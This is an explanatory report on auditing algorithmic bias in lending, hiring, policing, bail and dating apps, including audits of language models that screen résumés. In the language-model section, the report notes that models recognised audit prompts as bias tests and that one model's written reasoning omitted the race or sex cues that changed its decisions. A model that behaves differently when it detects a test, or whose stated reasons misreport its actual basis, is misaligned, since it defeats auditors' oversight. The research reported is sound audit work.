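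Some labels accurately record an unfair world, a problem Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. If employers' discrimination has left black borrowers with less secure jobs, those borrowers may really default more often, and better measurement will not change that. A developer can over-sample some cases to make the data fairer than reality, much as the developer does in Danks and London's healthcare example. This is a moral decision, because the labels contain no mistake to correct.

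### People missing from the data

If nearly all the records come from one group, the system will learn weights that mostly suit that group. A developer might train a model on data from Boston and use it in Indianapolis. A medical dataset might represent adults aged 18 to 40 perfectly and still contain few pregnant people, because they are only about 5% of that population. A hospital might have records of an infectious disease only for patients who were ill enough to be tested.

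Many developers have trained image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures. About 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A system trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from India or Pakistan.

The face-analysis programs in Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study misjudged the sex of at most 0.8% of light-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women. Developers could easily miss this because the standard test sets, like the training data, included too few dark-skinned women. Suresh and Guttag report that they made up 7.4% of one common test set and 4.4% of another. On the second set, a program that got a third of dark-skinned women wrong and everybody else right would still be more than 98% accurate. Since the study, developers have tested other programs on more balanced sets,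 which has encouraged them to build models that work well for every group. The 2018 error rates describe the products of that time and should not be used to judge current ones.

Some technical choices make the effects of a data shortage worse. Developers sometimes shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and a smaller model retains mainly the patterns that occur most often. Some methods of protecting privacy limit how much a model can learn from any single record, which also reduces accuracy most for rare groups.

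If missing data is the cause, the error rate for the group should fall as the developer adds more of the group's records. An auditor can check this by training the model on a quarter, then half, then all of the records already available for the group. If the error rate is still falling at the end, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the features. Collecting more data only makes sense if the labels are acceptable, which rules out labels based on unfair ratings.

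### Why deleting race or sex often fails

Removing the protected attribute from the features is the most obvious remedy for bias, but it is not enough. The health tool never used race and was still biased. Even when a model does use the attribute directly, deleting it may achieve little if proxies remain.

Suppose 100 white and 100 black applicants with the same finances applied to a bank for loans, and its loan officers approved 80 of the white applicants and 40 of the black applicants. The bank then trains a model to predict the officers' decisions. It removes race from the data but keeps the district where each applicant lives.

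| | North district | South district |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 90 | 10 |
| Black applicants | 10 | 90 |
| Approved by the officers | 72 + 4 = 76 | 8 + 36 = 44 |
| Model's score for everyone in the district | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The average score is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.73 for white applicants and 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.47 for black applicants. With race included, the averages would have been 0.80 and 0.40, so deleting race leaves almost two-thirds of the gap. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it will accept 90% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants, a gap twice as large as the one the officers produced.

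Real data usually contain many proxies, and weak ones can add up. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked language models to guess the applicant's sex and ethnicity, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1. One model scored 0.47 for sex when the résumé listed only languages. The score rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly.

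How much a résumé reveals depends on the place and the attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, with identifying details and gendered wording removed. Sex was still easy to predict, partly from words such as "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented), but ethnicity was not.

An auditor can start by trying to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. If this fails, deleting the attribute has probably removed the information from the data. If it succeeds, the system could be using the information, but this does not prove that it is. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) similarly warns that measuring a disparity does not establish its cause. The auditor can then change the suspected proxy, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the auditor should ask whether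 the feature helps to predict an outcome that the system's owner has good reason to care about. Income may be correlated with race, but it also affects whether somebody can repay a loan. A hobby that reveals sex and predicts nothing about the job can be removed without making the predictions worse.

Deleting the attribute can also hurt the group it was meant to protect when a feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with a gap in their employment apply for loans, and the bank lends when the risk of default is below 20%. Most of the men lost a job, and 40 of the 100 will default. Most of the women were raising children, and 10 of the 100 will default. If the model includes sex as an input, it estimates the women's risk at 10%, and they get their loans. Without that input, it estimates everyone's risk at 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the bank refuses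 them all, including 90 women who would have repaid.

Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias, and note that methods that ignore group membership are unlikely to fix it. Aggregation bias also explains why a given COMPAS score overstated women's risk compared with men's. An auditor can detect it by checking calibration separately for each group, and the developer can correct it by training separate models or by letting one model use group membership as an input.

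The law may not allow a system to consider protected attributes, even to correct a disadvantage. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the paradox that a system must ignore these attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. He recommends altering the data before training, instead of just blocking the protected attribute.

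### Language models that screen job applicants

Some employers now screen applicants with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Tracing the cause of a disparity is much harder in these models. The employer sets the target by writing an instruction, but the developer controls the training data, and every word in a résumé is a potential feature. Auditors therefore rely mostly on a method that economists first used on human employers. They submit résumés that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the responses.

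The results conflict, sometimes even for the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of one version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in its screening of résumés. The other found no racial or gender bias, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models using about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants with identical education and work history, one with a distinctively black name and the other with a distinctively white one. Each model had to answer yes or no to giving each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among large American employers.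 Of the thirteen newer models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the twelve newer models given this test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of the models to behave well caused the reversal, but they did not test this. Because they tested only one model from 2023, they also can't show that its bias was typical of that generation.

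Realistic details can create a gap in a model that seemed fair. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and, in a simple test, found almost no difference by race or sex. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. Removing all mention of diversity from the company description had little effect.

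Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which one model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who read the reasons for each rejection would therefore not detect the bias. Models also responded to cues other than names, favouring applicants who listed an affiliation with a historically black college.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal activity. They averaged that activity over text about members of each group, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race or sex. When the model screened an applicant, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction. This kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked for college affiliations, although they had calculated the direction from a separate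 set of invented scenarios. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer can use this method only if it has access to the model's internal workings.

Other audits still find disadvantages for minorities and women. In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each variant with the original résumé and, separately, score every résumé from 1 to 100. The variants typical of Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tests, and those typical of Indian and Malay women ranked near the bottom. The gap between the best and worst groups' win rates averaged about 7 percentage points, and asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce it. Some of the added details may have been relevant to the jobs, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But when the researchers changed only the languages listed, the version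 associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. The details were deliberately stereotypical, so the gaps may be larger than they would be with ordinary résumés.

The result can also depend on what the employer asks the model for. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering both sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. But the male versions also used words like "decisive" and the female versions words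 like "empathetic". When both versions had the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models, and accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap where the effect was detectable. An employer who tested only the model's interview recommendations would miss this disadvantage.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Assertive, achievement-focused wording lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. The effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Few real résumés contain such a label, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

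The strongest evidence of little or no bias comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, indicating race and sex only by name. The models rated people individually, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. For rankings of job applicants, they could rule out an average penalty for black candidates of more than about a twentieth of a position. Their results for lending and emergency care were less precise. These findings do not contradict the Singapore study, because it did not use names.

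Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual method of comparing résumés that are identical except for the names. The models always ranked four such résumés as equal, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also tied résumés that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not proof of a hidden preference. To get a useful ranking, the researchers had to vary the quality of the résumés and balance it across groups. In these disguised tests, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a position, at least as much as the largest effect of race or sex.

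An employer auditing its own system should therefore use its real instructions and job advertisements, shuffle the order of candidates, and test every output it relies on, including pay. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend planting a known disparity to see whether the audit detects it. Their test reliably detected planted gaps of a quarter of a position or more, but not gaps of a tenth of a position.

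## Checking what happens once predictions are acted on

An auditor can run all the tests described so far before launch, using stored records or invented applicants, but some disadvantages appear only afterwards. The system's decisions change the records it later learns from and determine which outcomes anyone sees. Other organisations may adopt the same model, and the people who receive its scores may respond to them unevenly.

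### Feedback between decisions and records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted its formula from models of earthquakes and aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same area. Officers go to the areas with the highest predicted risk, and the crimes they find there are added to the records.

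Suppose 10 drug offences occur each week in each of two districts, East and West, but the police start with 12 offences on record in East and 10 in West. One patrol spends every week in the district with more recorded offences and detects half of the offences there. Nobody records offences in the other district.

| | Records in East | Records in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 55% |
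| After 1 week | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| After 4 weeks | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| After 10 weeks | 62 | 10 | 86% |

After ten weeks, East appears to have six times as much crime as West. West never gets a patrol, so nothing corrects the error. The system would even look accurate when tested on the stored records, because it predicts crime in East and the police then find it there.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined whether real police records could start such a loop. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching the demographics of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas around them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records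 for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

Up to this point the algorithm had only reproduced the pattern in the police records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime in each targeted area by 20%, and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the areas it had already targeted. They also assumed that people commit drug offences where they live, as Lum states in HRDAG's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

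*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. This rule is milder than the one in the table, because it divides patrols in proportion to past records instead of sending them all to one place. Even so, if the two districts have equal crime, the police never learn this, and the long-run split depends only on the starting records and luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance that the first ten recorded crimes all come from the same district is 2 in 11, compared with 1 in 512 if the police chose the district each day by tossing a coin.

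Small differences in crime make the problem worse. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another, the police eventually send every patrol to the second. With half the patrols, the second district produces 52.4% of new records, which is also its true share of crime. But the extra records bring more patrols, and with 60% of patrols it produces 62.3% of new records. Its share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of old ones, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

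Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. If these reports are accurate and get the same weight as crimes found on patrol, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district 53.6% of patrols, close to its fair share. The error grows when the districts differ more. A district with twice as much crime as the other would get 73% of patrols instead of its fair share of 67%.

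Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the software unchanged. The more often police visit a district, the larger the share of the crimes they find there that should be left out of the training data. Suppose police spend 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and find one crime a day. The training data would then include 10% of the 90 crimes from the first district and 90% of the 10 from the second, or nine from each. In simulations with Oakland data, the unrepaired urn model eventually sent every patrol to the district with the most crime, whose fair share was 56.7%. The repaired model settled near the correct figure. With the same repair, PredPol's predictions varied around the right ratio but remained noisy. The repair works only if a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either district and residents everywhere report crime at the same rate.

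The main criticism of these models is that most real systems use crimes reported by victims, such as burglary, rather than drug arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, make this point and analyse a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received a daily map of twenty small target areas, and each day was randomly assigned to use either the algorithm's map or a police analyst's. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

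The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately shift arrests towards minorities, compared with human analysts. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so any change the algorithm's patrols made to the crime records could have affected the analysts' maps too. The trial also did not count stops and searches, and could not show whether arrests were fair to begin with. Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the paper that introduced PredPol's method, but they and Valasik accept that a system trained on arrests or discretionary offences might give worse results.

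Outside evidence is scarce. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions that police had used, and that companies had not released the raw data independent researchers would need. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and that Oakland banned predictive policing in 2021.

Feedback loops can also form around one person. Kentucky's former bail score, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), added points for earlier convictions. People jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty, so a high score can lead to detention, a conviction and a higher score next time. Laufer's *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) shows by simulation that risk can build up over repeated decisions in ways that a single test of the score misses.

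If recorded crime becomes more concentrated in patrolled areas while residents' calls and victim surveys show no such change, that suggests a feedback loop in predictive policing. To check for one, the police need to label each crime record by its source and send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen areas. If random patrols find as much crime per visit in neglected areas as in targeted ones, the predictions are wrong. To check scores about individuals, an auditor has to follow the same people through several decisions.

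### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender sees its mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid. McKay describes the same imbalance in bail decisions, where a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses a court date.

Because of this imbalance, new data correct some errors and leave others in place. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. It estimates the risk at 10% for one group of 1,000 applicants, but their true risk is 25%. For another group of 1,000, it estimates 25%, but their true risk is 10%. The lender approves the first group, sees 250 people default, and raises its estimate. It refuses the second group, including the 900 people who would have repaid, so it gets no new data about them. Retraining the model every month would not correct this second error, and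 testing the model on the lender's own records would not reveal it.

The imbalance may also make human decision-makers harsher, because they get blamed only for lenient mistakes. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found support for this idea in a 2011 Kentucky law. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was scored as low, moderate or high. The law recommended that they set no money bail for the first two categories, without changing how the score worked. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges who followed it could share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong.

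A system may have hidden errors if the few members of a group who barely qualify do better than predicted. If their estimated risk was 19% and only 8% default, the lender is probably refusing many good borrowers just beyond the threshold. The most direct check is to approve a small random sample of the people the system would refuse. In the example above, the lender could lend to 50 of the 1,000 rejected applicants. If its estimate of 25% were right, it should expect 12 or 13 defaults, and would see five or fewer less than 1% of the time. At the true risk of 10%, it should expect five. The experiment costs money, and a default also harms the borrower, so the lender might use smaller loans or sample only people near the threshold.

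A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random to see who reoffends, but it may assign cases to judges at random, which lets researchers compare strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 8 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 reoffend. If the judges differ only in strictness, 4 of the 20 extra people released by the lenient judge reoffended, which indicates how risky the strict judge's borderline detainees were. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, describes a study that used random assignment to assess when overriding a score improved decisions.

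Another approach is to compare similar people who received different decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial in Utah to estimate how well judges alone, judges with a score, and the score alone would perform. The researchers had all the information that the judges saw, which makes it more plausible that the people they compared were similar. Most lenders and employers do not keep such complete records. A dating app's data is also incomplete, because the app cannot observe whether a user would have liked a profile it never showed.

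### Many employers using one model

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both use the same model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about 3 in every 10,000 good applicants. If they use one model that gives each applicant the same answer every time, all five will reject the same 2,000 of those 10,000. An audit of any single employer would show a 20% error rate in both cases.

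*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation. It found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people, but results were mixed when developers instead adapted one large general-purpose model to different tasks. The lawsuit over Workday's hiring software has brought similar complaints about repeated rejection to court.

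Sharing a model can also make employers' choices worse overall, even if the shared model is more accurate than the method each would use alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen in a wide range of standard models of hiring.

Two firms take turns hiring one person each from three applicants, two good and one bad. At first, each firm has its own ranking, which puts the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The first firm therefore makes a bad hire 10% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm chooses between the bad applicant and the remaining good one, and its ranking puts the bad one ahead 30% of the time. Overall, the bad applicant gets a job 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of the time.

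Both firms then switch to a better ranking, which puts the bad applicant first 5% of the time, second 40% and last 55%. Together they now hire the top two people on the same list, so the bad applicant gets a job 45% of the time. The new ranking is more accurate, but the second firm no longer evaluates the applicants independently.

Recent work suggests that the overall loss from firms sharing an algorithm is usually modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its model of a hiring market, a shared algorithm poses no grave risk to total welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms could share a model that combines many separate assessments of each applicant. In its simulations, a combined model did slightly better than separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared model did worse than both. These results are reassuring about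 the average quality of hires, but that average can be high even when every firm rejects the same good applicants.

An employer can't tell from its own records whether other employers are rejecting the same people. A software vendor or regulator with data from several employers can count the people all of them reject and compare this with the number expected if the employers made their mistakes independently. The comparison should cover only applicants who were suitable for the jobs, since good systems ought to agree about unsuitable ones. Buying from different vendors may not make the mistakes independent, because most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned in the same direction on race. Employers can choose at random among applicants with nearly equal scores, so that the same small difference doesn't decide every application.

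### People who respond to scores unevenly

A risk score usually goes to a judge, doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 participants online to test how people use such scores. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date before trial. Some participants also saw a score from a tool that did not use race.

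Green and Chen measured how far the risk score moved people's estimates. For example, if people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, and people who see a score of 60% estimate it at 52%, the estimate has moved 60% of the way to the score. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way for both races. When it was higher, they moved 68% of the way for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants.

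The second difference came mainly from criminal records. Participants raised their risk estimates for earlier arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted, and the black defendants had more of them. The effects were fairly small. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a gap that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Seeing the score made participants more accurate for defendants of both races, though still less accurate than the score alone.

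A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked some of their 2,140 participants to estimate risk and others to decide whether to detain defendants or approve loans. Participants who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In a simulation, this shift reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. In the loan task, the score made participants about twice as likely to reject an applicant whose perceived risk was 30%. Participants did not seem to notice that their priorities had changed.

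None of these participants were judges, and the evidence from real courts is mixed. The first randomised trial of a risk score in court took place in Wisconsin and covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score made no significant difference to their errors, overall or by race. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that when a judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher. The trial makes a large effect unlikely in that court, but it could easily have missed a racial difference as small as the one in the 2019 experiment.

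The racial pattern is clearer in other courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing a study by Stevenson and Doleac, report that Virginia judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give black defendants longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment after Virginia adopted the score. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites further studies in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and punished black and Latino ones.

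An auditor should look for differences in decisions between groups with the same score. This requires the organisation to record the score, the final decision and the reason for any override. A difference does not prove bias, because a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out. In one study of 62 judges described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some outperformed the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although these were weak predictors of risk. An auditor should therefore check whether overrides led to better predictions for each group. To measure the effect of the score, the organisation can show it in a random half of cases and compare the decisions with those in the other half.

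## How users' preferences turn into unequal recommendations

A dating app learns from its users' choices, so it can predict those choices correctly and still give some users far fewer suggestions and matches than others. Part of the gap may come from the size of each group. Very different preferences can produce nearly the same number of likes, so counting likes is not enough to find out what users want.

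### Same-group preference and racial hierarchy

Suppose 90% of an app's users belong to group A and 10% to group B. All users like half of the profiles they see from their own group and a fifth of those from the other group. If the app shows profiles at random, nine in ten people who see any given profile belong to A. The average chance that a viewer likes the profile is:

A profile: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

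B profile: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

Members of B get about half as many likes as members of A, although the two groups have identical preferences. The whole gap comes from the groups' sizes. If a group makes up a share s of the users, the chance that a member gets a like is 0.2 + 0.3s, so with two groups of equal size, everyone would have a 35% chance.

The gap in matches is wider because a match requires two likes. If the two decisions are independent, two people from the same group match 25% of the time and a mixed pair 4% of the time. On average, an A user matches with 22.9% of the people the app pairs them with, and a B user with 6.1%.

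Now suppose that everybody, including the members of B, likes half of the A profiles and a fifth of the B profiles. This is a racial hierarchy, in which most groups favour one group and avoid another, rather than the same-group preference of the first case, where each group favours its own members. A profiles now get likes from 50% of viewers and B profiles from 20%, which is hard to distinguish from the earlier result, but the difference becomes clear if the groups are the same size. The third row of the table adds a mixture, in which B users slightly prefer their own group but are much more open to A than A users are to B.

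| Pattern | A users like A / B profiles | B users like A / B profiles | Likes for A / B profiles, 90/10 split | Likes for A / B profiles, 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group preference | 50% / 20% | 20% / 50% | 47% / 23% | 35% / 35% |
| Hierarchy | 50% / 20% | 50% / 20% | 50% / 20% | 50% / 20% |
| Mixture | 50% / 20% | 45% / 50% | 49.5% / 23% | 47.5% / 35% |

To tell these patterns apart, an auditor needs a separate like rate for each combination of viewer's group and profile's group.

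The distinction matters more once the app ranks people. In a simple example that ignores sex, an app with 100 users shows each user the five people they are most likely to like. Under the same-group preference, A users see only A profiles and B users see only B profiles. Members of both groups appear on five lists on average, so they get equal exposure, but the app separates the groups completely and leaves each B user with nine possible partners. Under the hierarchy, all 100 users see only A profiles. An app that showed everyone the most popular profiles would show no B profiles under either pattern, even to B users who prefer their own group.

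### What studies of daters have found

Both patterns appear in real data. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an American dating site that let users search for and write to each other without intervening, so a recommender is unlikely to have created the results. *What Makes You Click?* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) studied 3,702 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. Users searched by age and location, opened a profile, and decided whether to send an email. The researchers therefore knew whom each user had seen and passed over, and could compare profiles that were alike in age, income, education, looks and other traits.

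When a typical man opened the profile of an otherwise typical woman of his own ethnicity, he emailed her 18.7% of the time. When a white man opened a black woman's profile, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A typical woman emailed comparable men of her own ethnicity 15.5% of the time, and the rate was 12 points lower when a white woman viewed an Asian man's profile. These estimates adjust for looks using student volunteers' ratings of the photographs, so if those ratings were racially biased, the adjustment would hide part of the effect of race.

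*Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (2010), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives separate estimates for each pair of ethnic groups. The table converts its estimates for white users into the odds that they email someone of another ethnic group, relative to the odds that they email a white person with a similar profile. A value of 1 would mean that race made no difference.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
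|---|---|---|---|
| White men contacting women | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| White women contacting men | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

White users preferred white partners but also had preferences among the other groups, so the three numbers in each row differ. White women avoided Asian men much more than black or Hispanic men, and white men avoided black women most. The data on minority users' preferences are much weaker. *What Makes You Click?* estimated 31 race effects, and 30 pointed towards a preference for one's own group, but most of those for non-white women and half of those for non-white men were not statistically significant. Only 1.6% of the women studied, about 45 people, were black.

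Some users might have avoided writing to people they liked because they expected to be rejected. The researchers tested for this by adding each person's estimated chance of getting a reply to their model, which barely changed the estimated preferences. The researchers also simulated which couples would form if people followed these preferences, and concluded that same-race preferences are an essential source of same-race marriage. Segregation in daily life is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people marry within their race.

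An app that relied on users' stated preferences would have predicted men's choices fairly well but women's badly. On their profiles, 80% of men and 55% of women said a partner's ethnicity didn't matter. The men who said this showed no same-race preference when they sent emails. The women who said it were about 8 points less likely to contact a man of another ethnicity, and their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the women who had asked for a partner of their own ethnicity.

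Studies of stated preferences provide clearer evidence of hierarchy because they cover more minority users. Robnett and Feliciano (2011), in *Patterns of racial-ethnic exclusion by internet daters*, examined which groups people were willing to date. According to UC Irvine, their sample came from Yahoo's personal ads between September 2004 and May 2005 and included users aged 18 to 50 in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. Among more than 6,000 heterosexual profiles, Asian, black and Latino users were more willing to date white people than white users were to date them. Users excluded Asian men more often than Asian women, and black women more often than black men. They also often excluded Asian Indians and Middle Easterners, despite these groups' high incomes.

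If every group preferred its own members equally strongly, exclusion would be mutual, so this asymmetry suggests a hierarchy. But it may overstate the hierarchy, because some minority users may include white people for practical reasons. On a mostly white site, a black user who refuses to date white people rules out most possible partners, while a white user who refuses to date black people rules out few.

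OkCupid published its users' ratings of each other between 2009 and 2014, and later removed them from its site. Williams reports the 2014 figures in *Not My Type*. They show how much higher or lower each group of women rated Asian and black men than other men on the site.

| Women doing the rating | Asian men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | +24% | −27% |
| Black | −13% | +23% |
| Latina | −14% | −16% |
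| White | −12% | −8% |

Asian and black women favoured men of their own race, as a same-group preference would predict, but every other group also rated Asian and black men lower. Williams notes that non-black men also rated black women lower, while Asian and Latina women did not face the same penalty. These are simple averages from a company's records, unadjusted for age, education or anything else in a profile, but the pattern for Asian men and black women matches the one in the academic studies.

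Lin and Lundquist studied how race, sex and education together shaped contact between heterosexual daters. *Who is Dating Whom* (Xia, Tu and colleagues, 2014) summarizes their finding that preference for one's own race dominated the search for a partner among both men and women. The two sociologists later wrote a book with Celeste Curington, who described its findings in an interview with Plata (2023), *Online Dating Creates New Forms of Digital Racism*. They found that every group, including gay men and lesbians, was generally most likely to ignore black women, and that white women were the most likely to exclude black daters. Race mattered more than body weight or class.

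People seem more open to dating someone of another race when the other person makes the first move. Kevin Lewis analysed two and a half months of messages among 126,134 heterosexual OkCupid users, according to UC San Diego's *Race and Romance, Online*. Most users wrote first to people of their own race, but they answered messages from people of other races more often than earlier research had suggested. Mediaite reports that the tendency to write first to one's own race was strongest among Asian and Indian users and weakest among white users. After replying to someone of another race, users also started more interracial conversations. Global Dating Insights' *Racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) puts the increase in their interracial exchanges at 115%, but Lewis told KPBS (2013) that the effect lasted only about a week.

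Users who replied may already have been in a more open mood, so the study can't prove that the messages changed their preferences. It does show that "observed preference" depends on which behaviour an app tracks. A recommender trained only on first messages would estimate a stronger aversion to other races among users than one also trained on replies.

Raw message counts can be a misleading measure of preference, because they also depend on who is available. One study found that black users were ten times as likely to contact a white user as white users were to contact a black one. Yet on a site that is 80% white and 8% black, users who chose at random would produce the same ratio. Xia and colleagues compared messages on a large Chinese dating site with random choice and found that men's apparent preference for shorter women mostly disappeared, since a randomly chosen woman is usually shorter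 than the man.

*Interaction Patterns of Men Who Have Sex With Men* examined a gay dating app in seven US cities and found that the amount of sorting by race varied from city to city. In Birmingham, Alabama, black users started 82.5% of their chats with other black users. But men of other races there also tended to start chats with black users, so the chats were barely sorted by race. On a scale from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (complete separation), Birmingham scored 0.02 and Los Angeles 0.31. An app that assumed one racial pattern for the whole country would make wrong predictions about many of its users. Most other studies cover heterosexuals, and Rafalow, Feliciano and Robnett note in *Racialized Femininity and Masculinity in the Preferences of Online Same-sex Daters* that researchers have paid especially little attention to lesbians.

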